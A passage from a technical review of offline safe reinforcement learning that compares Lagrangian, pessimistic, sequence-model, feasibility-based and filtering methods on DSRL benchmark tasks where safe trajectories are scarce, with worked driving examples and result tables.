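| Cloning | 0.55 / 2.04 | 0.94 / 1.50 | 0.62 / 3.48 | 0.73 / 2.53 | 0.59 / 3.39 | 0.82 / 3.29 | 0 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.51 / 1.96 | 0.96 / 2.31 | 0.76 / 5.19 | 0.76 / 2.62 | 0.79 / 3.25 | 0.88 / 3.90 | 0 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.65 / 4.38 | 0.55 / 8.44 | 0.10 / 3.72 | 0.89 / 2.84 | 0.80 / 2.89 | 0.89 / 4.03 | 0 |
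| CPQ | 0.25 / 1.34 | 0.63 / 1.43 | 0.13 / 2.29 | 0.39 / 0.73 | 0.64 / 0.12 | 0.01 / 3.16 | 2 |
| COptiDICE | 0.63 / 3.13 | 0.90 / 0.28 | 0.71 / 3.87 | 0.73 / 2.83 | 0.52 / 3.56 | 0.35 / 0.12 | 2 |
| CDT | 0.35 / 1.56 | 0.96 / 0.67 | 0.84 / 7.56 | 0.73 / 1.36 | 0.71 / 2.39 | 0.17 / 1.08 | 1 |
| FISOR | 0.17 / 0.04 | 0.85 / 0.15 | 0.44 / 2.52 | 0.28 / 0.00 | 0.24 / 0.15 | 0.49 / 0.02 | 5 |

BCQ-Lag's normalised cost ranged from 1.96 to 5.19, or an average cost of about 39 to 104 per episode. BEAR-Lag's ranged from 2.84 to 8.44, or about 57 to 169 per episode. Only Yao and colleagues' method, which trains a policy on generated data, stayed within budget on all six tasks.

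Each figure comes from three runs, so some of these verdicts are uncertain. CPQ's cost on CarRun was 1.43 with a standard deviation of 1.82, and CDT's on DroneCircle was 1.08 with a standard deviation of 0.62, so either could have been on the other side of the budget with different random seeds. Others are much more certain, such as the one for BCQ-Lag on CarCircle, where the cost was 3.25 with a standard deviation of 0.28.

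The comparison also included conservative and "hybrid" datasets for BallCircle and CarCircle. The hybrid datasets lack trajectories of medium reward and medium cost. Yao and colleagues report that most existing methods failed to learn a safe policy on these datasets too, so a shortage of safe trajectories can't be the only reason they fail.

### Lagrangian methods near the behaviour policy

A Lagrangian method turns the cost budget into a price. Writing $J_r(\pi)$ and $J_c(\pi)$ for the expected reward and cost of a policy $\pi$, and $\pi_\beta$ for the behaviour policy, it solves

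$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \ \max_{\pi:\ D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)\le\varepsilon}\ \Big\{J_r(\pi)+\lambda\,\big[\kappa-J_c(\pi)\big]\Big\}.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each unit of cost. During training, the method raises $\lambda$ when the estimated cost is above the budget and lowers it when the cost is below. The constraint on the divergence $D$, called the behaviour regulariser, keeps the policy near the logged actions. BCQ does this by choosing among actions from a generative model of the log, while BEAR constrains the policy directly.

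With a mostly unsafe log, the price can rise without limit and still not produce a safe policy. Suppose that each episode in the earlier cloning example, with costs of 10 and 60 and a budget of 20, is a single choice between careful and reckless driving. A safe policy must then drive carefully at least 80 percent of the time. If the careful drivers produced a share $q$ of the log and the policy drives carefully with probability $p$, the usual measure of divergence is

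$$D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The table shows the lowest cost a policy can reach if the regulariser limits this divergence to 0.5.

| Safe share $q$ | Cost of a perfect clone | Highest permitted $p$ | Lowest permitted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35.0 | 0.95 | 12.4 |
| 24% | 48.0 | 0.71 | 24.3 |
| 5% | 57.5 | 0.38 | 41.1 |

The divergence from the logged data needed to drive carefully all the time is $\ln(1/q)$, where $q$ is the safe share, which gives 0.7 at a safe share of 50 percent and 3.0 at 5 percent. The regulariser allows enough divergence for a safe policy at 50 percent but not at 24 percent. At 24 percent, the estimated cost never falls to the limit of 20, so the multiplier keeps rising until reward hardly matters, but the policy is already as careful as the regulariser permits. Loosening the regulariser would help only if the critics were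 reliable further from the logged data.

Yao and colleagues attribute the failures of BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag to a regulariser that pushes the policy towards unsafe behaviour, but their results fit only part of this explanation. A policy that has to stay near the log while minimising cost should incur no more cost than a clone, but BCQ-Lag incurred more than cloning on four of the six tasks and BEAR-Lag on five. BCQ-Lag also earned more reward than the clone on five tasks. These policies had moved away from the average of the log towards more reward and more cost. A cost critic that underestimates could cause this, because the multiplier then stays low while reward draws the policy towards the tempting trajectories. Yao and colleagues don't report the multipliers or the critics' estimates, which would show whether that happened.

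Results on the complete benchmark logs show the pull towards the data more clearly. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024), which introduced FISOR, tested methods on 26 DSRL tasks with budgets of 5 or 10. BCQ-Lag exceeded the budget on all 26. On the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks, its average reward (0.71) and average normalised cost (10.63) were almost identical to those of cloning (0.72 and 10.58). On the other two groups of tasks, its average cost was about twice that of cloning. Zheng and colleagues attribute the instability to coupled training, in which the reward critic, cost critic, policy and multiplier all learn from one another, so a small error in one can spread to the rest.

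### Why errors in cost do more harm than errors in reward

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that errors in cost estimates do more damage than errors in reward estimates. This is because a method compares reward estimates with each other, but compares each cost estimate with a fixed budget.

| Policy | True reward | True cost | Cost estimated 20% too low | Cost estimated 10% too high |
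|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 50 | 8 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| Brisk | 70 | 19 | 15.2 | 20.9 |
| Fast | 90 | 24 | 19.2 | 26.4 |

With correct cost estimates, the learner chooses the brisk policy, and adding 10 to every reward estimate or doubling them all doesn't change that choice. If the cost estimates are 20 percent too low, the fast policy appears to meet the budget, so the learner chooses it and exceeds the budget by 20 percent. If they are 10 percent too high, the learner rejects the brisk policy and loses 20 points of reward, even though that policy meets the budget.

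The Lagrangian multiplier responds to the same comparison and settles when the estimated cost equals the budget $\kappa$, provided the regulariser leaves enough room to reach that point. If the critic underestimates the cost by $b$, the true cost then settles at $\kappa+b$. An underestimate of 3 gives a normalised cost of 1.15 at a budget of 20 and 1.30 at a budget of 10.

Errors in reward estimates are harmless only if they affect all policies equally. If the critic overestimates the reward or underestimates the cost of an action missing from the log, the learner may wrongly choose that action. With cost estimates, even a uniform error can change the outcome.

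A learner that searches for high reward among policies that appear to meet the cost budget favours those whose cost it has underestimated. Scarce safe data make this worse, because the cost estimates for safe policies are less precise. The learner is more likely to find an unsafe policy that appears safe when the estimates are noisier and when it compares more policies.

The harm also depends on where the best safe policy lies. Liu and colleagues compare the highest reward among the trajectories within the budget with the highest among those at or above it. If the safe trajectories include the most rewarding one, a learner that maximises reward will probably be safe. Liu and colleagues found that standard offline methods, which have no cost constraint, could do well on such datasets. If the most rewarding trajectories are over budget, as in tempting datasets, the best safe policy is likely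 to lie right at the limit, where a small cost error makes it unsafe.

Diffusion planners generate a plan, such as a stretch of future driving, before each action. They start from random noise and remove it in small learned steps, and some steer this process with a learned predictor of total cost. *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a low and unstable correlation between predicted and true costs on several DSRL tasks. These predictors have to judge partly noisy plans, which is harder than a cost critic's ordinary task, so the correlation doesn't measure the accuracy of cost critics in general.

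They also tested the asymmetry directly on their own planner, SDGD (Safe Decoupled Guidance Diffusion), which receives the cost limit as an input and uses a learned predictor only to increase reward. When they swapped the roles, so that the planner received the reward as an input and a predictor steered it away from cost, normalised cost rose above 1 on all five tasks they tried, ranging from 1.11 to 9.38, compared with 0.03 to 0.63 for the original.

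### CPQ and the loss of reward

CPQ deals with uncertain cost estimates by assuming the worst. It assigns high estimated costs to actions that differ from the logged ones, treating unfamiliar actions as unsafe. It then lets the reward critic learn only from actions that pass the cost test:

$$Q_r(s,a)\ \leftarrow\ r+\gamma\,\mathbf{1}\!\left[Q_c(s',a')\le\kappa\right]Q_r(s',a').$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the policy's action there, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the estimated cost is within the limit and 0 otherwise. If the estimated cost exceeds the limit, all reward after the current step counts as zero.

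This works if enough actions pass the test. In a mostly unsafe log, many logged actions fail because they are costly, and the unlogged ones fail because they are unfamiliar. Suppose a fraction $p$ of next actions passes, independently at each step. Reward $k$ steps ahead is then weighted by $(\gamma p)^k$ instead of $\gamma^k$, and the critic's effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma p)$ steps. With $\gamma=0.99$, that is 100 steps if every action passes, about 9 if 90 percent pass, and about 2 if half pass. With a two-step horizon, the critic assigns little value to a car setting off towards its destination.

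On the tempting datasets, CPQ earned less than the clone on five of the six tasks, often by a wide margin. The exception was CarCircle, where it earned a reward of 0.64 against the clone's 0.59, at a normalised cost of 0.12. Yao and colleagues call this behaviour over-conservative, but CPQ exceeded the budget on four tasks, which a conservative policy should not do. On DroneCircle it had almost no reward and an average cost of about 63. If nearly every action fails the test, the reward critic can barely distinguish good actions from bad ones, and a policy trained on it may be erratic rather than cautious.

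CPQ can fail by being too pessimistic on one log and not pessimistic enough on another. In Zheng and colleagues' results on the complete logs, it was safe on all nine driving tasks, but its reward was slightly below zero, so the car achieved next to nothing. On BallRun and CarRun, it had rewards of 0.85 and 1.06 but normalised costs above 10.

### COptiDICE and the price of large weights

COptiDICE avoids evaluating unlogged actions. It clones the logged ones, weighted by the density ratio $w(s,a)=d(s,a)/\mu(s,a)$ between the policy it wants and the log. In simplified form, it finds the weights by solving

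$$\max_{w\ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[w\,r]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f(w)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[w\,c]\le\bar\kappa ,$$

where $\bar\kappa$ is the budget expressed as an average cost per step. A further constraint ensures that some policy could actually produce the weighted steps. The function $f$ penalises weights far from 1, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty acts as another behaviour regulariser. If safe steps make up a share $q$ of the log, moving all the weight onto them requires a weight of $1/q$ on each and 0 on the rest. With the common choice $f(w)=\tfrac12(w-1)^2$, the average penalty is

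$$\tfrac12\left[q\left(\tfrac1q-1\right)^2+(1-q)\right]=\frac{1-q}{2q}.$$

The divergence between the safe steps and the whole dataset is 0.5 when the safe share $q$ is 50 percent, about 1.6 at 24 percent and 9.5 at 5 percent. Unlike a hard limit on divergence, a penalty doesn't rule out a safe policy. But an $\alpha$ that suits a balanced dataset can be far too large for a mostly unsafe one, since the penalty for moving to the safe steps grows roughly as $1/q$. A much smaller $\alpha$ lets the method put large weights on a handful of steps, and the estimated cost then depends on those few samples.

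On the tempting datasets, COptiDICE stayed within budget on CarRun and DroneCircle but had normalised costs of 2.83 to 3.87 on the other four tasks. Its costs on those four were all higher than the clone's, so the weights did not shift the policy towards the safe part of the log. Scarcity can't fully explain this, because on the complete logs, at a budget of 10, Chen and colleagues list COptiDICE as safe on only two of 38 tasks. Zheng and colleagues suspect the cause is that such methods learn their weights by minimising the squared error of an equation that links each state's value to the next state's.

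### CDT and the cost that few trajectories match

The Constrained Decision Transformer has no critic, multiplier or explicit constraint. At each step of a logged trajectory, the model receives the recent states and actions, together with two numbers: the reward the trajectory went on to earn and the cost it went on to incur. It learns to predict the action that the driver took next:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \sum_{\tau\in\mathcal{D}}\sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta\!\left(a_t\mid \hat R_t,\hat C_t,s_{\le t},a_{<t}\right),\qquad \hat R_t=\sum_{t'\ge t}r_{t'},\quad \hat C_t=\sum_{t'\ge t}c_{t'} .$$

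To run the policy, the user sets initial values of $\hat R$ and $\hat C$, such as a high reward and a cost of 20. After each step, the program subtracts the reward and cost just received. The model then produces actions that tended to go with those remaining totals in the log. The user can therefore change the cost budget without retraining the model.

Asking a model for a given reward and cost works as long as the dataset contains trajectories that resemble the request. In a tempting dataset, some trajectories have a low cost and many have a high reward, but few have both. A request for both lies outside the data, so the model must extrapolate, and its training objective doesn't specify which target takes priority. Su, Peng and colleagues argue in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that such models are flawed because they treat reward and cost alike,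 when reward is a flexible target and cost is a limit. They find that this makes compliance with the limit unreliable, particularly when the model encounters cost trajectories outside the training distribution.

In the car example, only 12 of 1,000 drives are both safe and quick. If the company requests a quick drive at a cost of 20, the model has learned from hundreds of quick drives and hundreds of safe ones, and it may mostly imitate the quick ones. The error can also build up over a drive. Once the car has incurred its permitted cost, the remaining target is zero or negative, but the logged drivers in that situation usually went on to incur more.

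CDT's result on DroneRun fits this account. On the tempting dataset, its normalised cost was 7.56, which is an average cost of about 151 in episodes of at most 200 steps. The standard deviation of the normalised cost was only 0.33, so the failure was consistent across runs. The clone's cost was less than half as high. On the complete DroneRun log, however, CDT is one of the better methods. Haroon and Fleming found a cost of 2.9 with a high reward, and Zheng and colleagues' figures imply a cost of 1.5. The studies differ in budget and target cost, but those differences are small compared with a rise in cost of at least fiftyfold.

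CarRun was the exception, where CDT had the highest reward of any method within budget (0.96) at a normalised cost of 0.67. COptiDICE and FISOR also met the budget, with rewards of at least 0.85, and cloning came closer to it than on any other task, with a cost of 1.50. The tempting CarRun dataset probably still contained safe, high-reward trajectories.

### FISOR and the states that appear hopeless

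FISOR replaces the budget with a stricter aim, which is to have no violations at all wherever that is possible. It first estimates the feasible region, the set of states from which some policy can avoid every future violation. A function $h(s)$ is positive if state $s$ violates the safety limit and zero or negative if it does not. The feasibility value

$$V_h^*(s)=\min_{\pi}\max_{t}\,h(s_t),\qquad s_0=s,$$

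is the worst violation that lies ahead under the safest policy. A car travelling at a moderate speed towards a queue is in a feasible state if it can still stop in time. One that is too close to stop has already left the feasible region, even though it has not yet hit anything.

Zheng and colleagues estimate this value from logged actions alone. They train an action value $Q_h(s,a)$ towards $(1-\gamma)h(s)+\gamma\max\{h(s),V_h(s')\}$, and fit $V_h(s)$ to the lower end of the action values in each state. The fit uses an asymmetric squared loss, which at their setting of 0.9 gives errors below $V_h$ nine times the weight of errors above it. FISOR then learns the policy by weighted cloning, with weights

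$$w(s,a)=\begin{cases}\exp\!\left(\alpha_1A_r^*(s,a)\right)\mathbf{1}\!\left[Q_h^*(s,a)\le 0\right] & \text{if } V_h^*(s)\le 0,\\[4pt] \exp\!\left(-\alpha_2A_h^*(s,a)\right) & \text{if } V_h^*(s)>0.\end{cases}$$

$A_r^*$ is how much more reward an action leads to than is usual for that state, $A_h^*$ is the corresponding quantity for violations, and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ control how sharply the weights favour better actions. In feasible states the policy imitates rewarding safe actions, while in infeasible states it ignores reward and imitates the actions that reduce the violation most. The policy is a diffusion model. To act, FISOR draws 16 candidate actions from it and takes the one with the lowest $Q_h^*$.

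There is no multiplier, and the method never uses the budget, so it avoids the problem of comparing a biased estimate with a threshold of 20. It still needs to tell positive from negative feasibility values, and this is where a shortage of safe data has its effect. Suppose that in some state a fraction $q_s$ of the logged actions has a value of $-1$ (safe) and the rest a value of $+1$ (unsafe). Minimising the asymmetric loss gives

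$$V_h=\frac{0.1\,(1-q_s)-0.9\,q_s}{0.1\,(1-q_s)+0.9\,q_s},$$

which is zero or negative only if $q_s$ is at least 10 percent. Below that, FISOR classes the state as infeasible although the log shows a safe way out, and the policy stops seeking reward there. If unsafe actions have larger values than safe ones, the required share is higher. The feasible region therefore shrinks as safe actions become rarer, which costs reward before it costs safety.

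On the tempting datasets, FISOR met the budget on five of the six tasks, usually with a cost close to zero, but earned less reward than the clone on all six. Its rewards on BallRun, BallCircle and CarCircle were between 0.17 and 0.28. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the lack of trajectories with low cost and high reward, but only CarCircle's reward was substantially higher with complete data. Zheng and colleagues report 0.18, 0.34 and 0.40 for the same three tasks with complete data. For DroneCircle and CarRun they report 0.48 and 0.73, compared with 0.49 and 0.85 on the tempting datasets. The two papers scale reward slightly differently, so small differences mean little. FISOR's low reward seems to come mostly from its aim of zero violations, which leaves nearly all of a budget of 20 unused.

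The shortage of safe data may have made FISOR unsafe on DroneRun. Its average cost was about 2.8 when trained on the complete dataset and about 50 when trained on the tempting one, against a budget of 20.

Two ablations of FISOR by Zheng and colleagues show which of its parts matter most when data are largely unsafe. The first estimated the feasible region with an ordinary cost critic. Because costs are never negative, an exact critic gives zero in a feasible state, and any small positive error makes the state look infeasible. Average reward on the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks fell from 0.39 to about $-0.03$. The second set the weights for infeasible states to zero, so the policy had no examples of how to recover from danger. Normalised cost rose on all six navigation tasks tested and exceeded the budget on five, reaching 6.53 on CarButton2. Actions in dangerous states come mostly from unsafe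 trajectories, so this result is evidence that unsafe data contain useful information about safety.

The diffusion model was also important. When a single bell-shaped distribution over actions replaced it, the policy exceeded the budget on five of the same six tasks. A mixed log may contain both braking and overtaking in the same situation, and a single bell curve fitted to both puts most of its probability between them, on an action no driver chose.

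### Where methods stand in 2026

Chen and colleagues compared SDGD with seven earlier methods on all 38 DSRL tasks, using the complete logs and a cost budget of 10. SDGD generates plans from a model trained to represent trajectories whose total cost is within a given limit, then adjusts the plans towards higher reward. To stop this adjustment from favouring unsafe plans, they train the reward predictor with a large penalty on any trajectory that incurs a cost in its first few steps, which are the steps the planner carries out before planning again.

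Of the other methods, TREBI is a diffusion planner that uses a learned cost predictor, CAPS switches between several trained policies to suit the budget, and CCAC gives its policy and critics the budget as an input. The averages in the table cover all 38 tasks.

| Method | Tasks within budget (of 38) | Average reward | Average normalised cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDGD | 36 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| FISOR | 27 | 0.35 | 1.90 |
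| CAPS | 21 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
| CCAC | 20 | 0.18 | 5.38 |
| CPQ | 17 | 0.20 | 7.54 |
| CDT | 16 | 0.41 | 2.61 |
| TREBI | 14 | 0.28 | 1.94 |
| COptiDICE | 2 | 0.46 | 6.72 |

These counts come from Chen and colleagues' individual results and match the paper's totals except for CPQ and TREBI, which are 14 and 15 in the paper. SDGD's two failures were PointCircle1 and DroneCircle, where it had a normalised cost of 4.56 and a negative reward. Its advantage is in safety, since its average reward was slightly below FISOR's. On some navigation tasks, such as CarButton1 and CarButton2, it was safe but had a reward just below zero.

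Each of these comparisons comes from the developers of one of the methods tested, and results for the same baseline can differ between comparisons. Zheng and colleagues found FISOR safe on all nine SafetyGymnasium tasks they tested at a budget of 10. Chen and colleagues, using the same budget, found it safe on seven of those nine, with normalised costs of 1.31 on CarGoal1 and 1.75 on CarPush1, the two tasks it failed. A lead of nine tasks is larger than this two-task discrepancy, but the exact ranking of the methods in the middle of the table is uncertain.

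Complete logs can also contain few safe trajectories when the budget is tight. Only 9 to 11.4 percent of trajectories are safe in BallRun, BallCircle and CarCircle at a budget of 10, and 11 percent are safe in HopperVelocity at a budget of 20. SDGD, FISOR, CAPS, CCAC and CDT all met the budget of 10 on these four tasks, while COptiDICE and TREBI exceeded it on all four. Having only about 10 percent safe trajectories therefore did not by itself make CDT unsafe, yet CDT exceeded a budget of 20 on the tempting versions of BallRun, BallCircle and CarCircle. The likelier cause is that the tempting datasets lacked safe trajectories with high rewards, although the two studies trained CDT separately and the percentage of safe trajectories in the tempting datasets is unknown.

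Chen and colleagues tested SDGD at budgets of 10, 20 and 30 on four tasks, and with a budget that changed from 1 to 3 to 10 during an episode. SDGD kept its cost below the limit in these tests. Lowering the budget reduces the share of safe trajectories in a log without removing any trajectories, and Chen and colleagues did not test SDGD on logs with safe trajectories removed. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares RCDT and CDT on such logs for HopperVelocity.

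## Does it help to discard or down-weight the unsafe trajectories?

A policy cloned from a mostly unsafe dataset is unsafe because it imitates the whole mixture, so the simplest remedy is to delete the unsafe trajectories before cloning. BC-Safe, one of DSRL's baselines, clones only the trajectories whose total cost is within the budget. It has no cost critic or multiplier and requires only a label for whether each trajectory was safe.

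### Cloning only the safe trajectories

*Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (Gong, Kumar and Varakantham, 2025) reports results for BC-Safe and for BC-All, a clone of the whole log, averaged over three cost budgets and three training runs. BC-All met the budget on 7 of the 38 DSRL tasks and BC-Safe on 31. Average reward was lower with BC-Safe, falling from 0.46 to 0.34 in SafetyGymnasium, from 0.64 to 0.52 in BulletSafetyGym and from 0.42 to 0.18 in MetaDrive. The loss of reward varied widely between tasks. On HalfCheetahVelocity, filtering cut normalised cost from 13.1 to 0.54 and reward only from 0.97 to 0.88. On mediumsparse, a driving task with light traffic, reward fell from 0.83 to 0.33.

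After filtering, the safe share matters only because a lower share of a fixed-size log means fewer safe trajectories. Adding reckless drives to the company's log leaves BC-Safe with the same 240 safe drives and the same policy, while deleting safe drives shrinks its training data. Filtering removes the pull towards unsafe behaviour but increases estimation error, because the policy learns from fewer examples.

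A perfect clone of trajectories that all met the budget will also meet it if cost depends only on the actions taken. If luck plays a part, the clone can exceed the budget, because filtering by cost also keeps reckless trajectories that happened to turn out well. Suppose that 40 of 100 drives are careful and cost 0. The other 60 are reckless, and half of them cost 0 while the other half cost 60. Filtering at a budget of 10 keeps the 40 careful drives and the 30 lucky reckless ones. A policy cloned from these 70 drives is reckless 43 percent of the time, and half of its reckless drives cost 60, so its average cost is about 12.9. This is lower than the 18 of a clone of the whole log but still over budget, even though every drive in its training data cost 0.

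This may explain some of BC-Safe's failures on navigation tasks with random layouts, such as PointButton2 (a normalised cost of 1.10). A shortage of data is a more plausible explanation for BallRun (1.46), where few trajectories are safe at the tightest budget. Neither explanation obviously fits the driving task hardsparse, where BC-Safe's normalised cost was 3.25 and BC-All's was 1.80. On the other eight driving tasks, BC-Safe's normalised cost was between 0.14 and 0.40.

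BC-Safe's advantage comes from which trajectories it keeps, not from training on fewer of them. Haroon and Fleming tested this on fifteen tasks by cloning the safe subset and other subsets of the same size. The safe subset gave safe policies on twelve tasks, random subsets on one, and the highest-reward trajectories on none. The lowest-reward trajectories gave safe policies on eight tasks, but failed badly on four of the five speed-limit tasks.

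### Making every safe trajectory match the budget

BC-Safe imitates slow and quick safe drives alike. A sequence model such as CDT can be given a high target reward, but it also needs a target cost, and few trajectories in a typical log have a total cost close to the budget. If the company sets the target cost to 20, a drive with a cost of 8 provides little direct guidance, although it is just as safe as one with a cost of 19.

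Su and colleagues address this with B2R (Boundary-to-Region). It first discards all trajectories over the budget $\kappa$. It then shifts the remaining-cost signal $\hat C_t$ of each safe trajectory $\tau$ so that it starts at the budget:

$$\hat C'_t=\hat C_t+\big(\kappa-C(\tau)\big).$$

For a drive with a total cost of 8, the original cost signal falls from 8 to 0. With a budget of 20, the shifted signal falls from 20 to 12. For a drive with a total cost of 19, the shifted signal falls from 20 to 1. The states, actions and reward signal stay the same. A transformer then learns to predict the logged actions in all the safe trajectories.

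The formula has a simple interpretation. The original signal is the trajectory's total cost minus the cost incurred so far, so the total cancels and leaves

$$\hat C'_t=\kappa-\sum_{k<t}c_k .$$

The shifted signal is the budget minus what the driver has already used, which is the same quantity the program computes when the policy acts. Unlike CDT's signal, it doesn't indicate how cautious the rest of the drive will be. B2R users therefore can't request a safer drive by lowering the target, as CDT users can, and B2R's safety comes mainly from the filter.

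Su and colleagues removed the shift and the filter in turn on nine tasks. Without the shift, cost rose in nearly all of them and often exceeded the budget, while reward stayed the same. Without the filter, cost also rose and results varied more between training runs, with slightly higher reward on some tasks. The formula explains why cost rises without the filter. An unsafe drive that cost 60 would also receive a signal starting at 20, so the model would learn to associate a budget of 20 with reckless driving.

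The complete method met the cost budget on 35 of 38 tasks, compared with 21 for CDT. It failed on CarCircle1, CarCircle2 and AntCircle, with normalised costs of 2.14, 1.90 and 1.36. Su and colleagues attribute these failures to logs in which high reward comes with high cost and too few trajectories show the precise control needed near a boundary. They also expect performance to fall where safe trajectories are very rare, and tested this by training on 5 to 100 percent of the safe data.

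Their safety theorem gives little information about scarcity because the number of safe trajectories does not appear in its bound. Having fewer would presumably increase $\sigma$, the maximum error per step in the model's cost predictions, which the theorem takes as given. The bound is also stronger than its assumptions support. If the planned cost is at least $\delta/2$ below the budget $\kappa$, the expected cost over $H$ steps is at most $\kappa-\delta/2+\sigma H$, not $\kappa-(\delta-\sigma H)$ as the theorem states. With a budget of 20, $\delta=8$ and $\sigma H=6$, a policy could plan for a cost of 16 and incur 22, although the theorem puts the limit at 18.

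### Learning what to avoid

Both methods discard the unsafe trajectories, which contain the only record of what goes wrong and also much good driving. Gong and colleagues' method, TraC (trajectory classification), uses them as examples of what to avoid. It builds two sets from the log. The desirable set contains the top $x$ percent of the safe trajectories by reward. The undesirable set contains all the unsafe trajectories and the bottom $y$ percent of the safe ones. The remaining safe trajectories belong to neither set.

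TraC begins with a clone of the whole log, which serves as a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and gives each trajectory the score

$$\psi(\tau,\pi)=\alpha\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} .$$

The score is positive if, on balance, the new policy is more likely than the reference to take the logged actions. With the logistic function $\sigma(\cdot)$, which turns a score into a probability, training maximises

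$$\lambda_d\sum_{\tau\in\text{desirable}}w_\tau\log\sigma(\psi)\;+\;\lambda_u\sum_{\tau\in\text{undesirable}}w_\tau\log\big(1-\sigma(\psi)\big).$$

The weights $w_\tau$ give more importance to desirable trajectories with high reward. The logistic function keeps training stable because making a trajectory less likely improves the objective less once that trajectory is already unlikely. Without this function, a method that minimised the log-probability of unsafe actions could improve its objective forever by pushing that probability towards zero.

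The factors $\lambda_d$ and $\lambda_u$ compensate for an uneven log by keeping $\lambda_dN_d/(\lambda_uN_u)$ at a constant $\eta$, where $N_d$ and $N_u$ are the sizes of the desirable and undesirable sets. For BulletSafetyGym, Gong and colleagues set $x$ to 50, $y$ to 0 and $\eta$ to 0.25. Applied to the company's log, these settings give 120 desirable and 760 undesirable drives, and each desirable drive counts about 1.6 times as much as an undesirable one. After 1,000 more reckless drives, it counts about 3.7 times as much, which keeps the balance between the sets unchanged. The reference policy is not reweighted. It clones the whole log, so it becomes more reckless as the safe share falls.

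The table gives average normalised reward, then average normalised cost, for the three parts of DSRL.

| Method | SafetyGymnasium (21 tasks) | BulletSafetyGym (8 tasks) | MetaDrive (9 tasks) | Tasks within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.42 / 2.06 | 7 |
| BC-Safe | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 | 31 |
| TraC | 0.40 / 0.92 | 0.61 / 0.52 | 0.53 / 0.55 | 34 |
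| B2R | 0.42 / 0.73 | 0.62 / 0.50 | 0.72 / 0.62 | 35 |

The gain over BC-Safe is mostly in reward, particularly on the driving tasks. The size of TraC's gain is uncertain because Su and colleagues report an average driving reward of only 0.35 for it. TraC was less safe than BC-Safe on two speed-limit tasks, with a normalised cost of 2.50 against 0.54 on HalfCheetahVelocity and 3.21 against 1.07 on SwimmerVelocity.

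Gong and colleagues varied the composition of the two sets on two tasks. On AntCircle, a larger $x$ lowered cost and left reward about the same, and cost was lowest when $y$ was zero. On the driving task mediummean, raising either $x$ or $y$ lowered both reward and cost. A larger $x$ gives the policy more safe examples but includes slower ones, which would explain why cost falls, sometimes along with reward. These sweeps divide the same log in different ways without removing any safe trajectories, so they don't show what happens when safe data are scarce. A company with one log and no simulator also could not run them to choose its settings.

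On three tasks, policies trained only on the undesirable set had very low reward and sometimes very high cost, because they had learned what to avoid but not what to do instead. Policies trained only on the desirable set had high reward and fairly low cost, and policies trained on both sets did best. The unsafe trajectories therefore seem to improve a policy that already has good examples to imitate, but they can't replace those examples.

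When Gong and colleagues changed the reference policy by omitting the initial cloning, average reward on BulletSafetyGym fell from 0.61 to 0.12 and normalised cost rose from 0.52 to 2.71. When they instead used a uniform distribution as the reference, reward was unchanged but cost rose to 0.99. Nearly all of that increase came from AntCircle, where cost rose from 0.98 to 4.73.

OSIL, a method for learning from logs without reward or cost labels, relies even more on bad examples. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, assume a small set of non-preferred trajectories, which have high reward and high cost, such as recordings of drivers running red lights. They also assume a large "union" log of high-reward trajectories with varying costs. OSIL trains a cost model to assign a higher total cost $C$ to a non-preferred trajectory $\tau_N$ than to a union trajectory $\tau_U$, by maximising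 the probability

$$p=\frac{e^{C(\tau_N)}}{e^{C(\tau_N)}+e^{C(\tau_U)}} .$$

It then trains a policy by behavior cloning on the union log, penalizing the future cost that a critic estimates from this model. Burnwal and colleagues report that the resulting policies were nearly 2.8 times safer than those of the best existing method, averaged over speed-limit and navigation tasks.

OSIL never discards the unsafe part of the union log, so a low share of safe trajectories can harm it in two ways. The cloning term pulls the policy towards the unsafe majority, and the training signal for the cost model weakens. That signal relies on an assumed ordering in which union trajectories are less costly than non-preferred ones. If a fraction $q$ of the union trajectories are clearly less costly and the rest are equally costly, the ordering is correct with probability $q+(1-q)/2$, which is 75 percent when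 $q$ is 50 percent but only 52.5 percent when $q$ is 5 percent. Burnwal and colleagues acknowledge that the ordering is sometimes wrong but found no loss of performance in their experiments, where union trajectories were less costly on average. Their final training objective also has no numerical budget, so the strength of the penalty determines how safe the policy is.

### Whole trajectories or single steps

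A method can keep the entire log and give more weight to its safer steps, instead of keeping or discarding whole trajectories. Haroon and Fleming use a simple example to show how this can fail, even though it seems less wasteful.

Their example is a corridor of $T$ steps in which the state is just the step number. At each step the agent takes a safe action, which costs 0, or a risky one, which costs 1, and the cost budget is 0. A share $q$ of the logged trajectories comes from an expert who always acts safely. In the others, each action is safe with probability $p_s$, independently of the rest. The fraction of safe actions at every step is therefore

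$$\bar p=q+(1-q)\,p_s .$$

With $q=0.2$ and $p_s=0.7$, this is 0.76. A clone's only input is the step number, so its actions can't depend on whether it is continuing an expert's trajectory, and it takes the safe action with probability 0.76 at every step. Its chance of acting safely for all 10 steps is $0.76^{10}$, or about 6 percent, although about 22 percent of the logged trajectories were entirely safe. Its average cost is 2.4, the same as the log's.

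Suppose now that the method gives each safe action $W$ times the weight of a risky one. The clone then acts safely with probability

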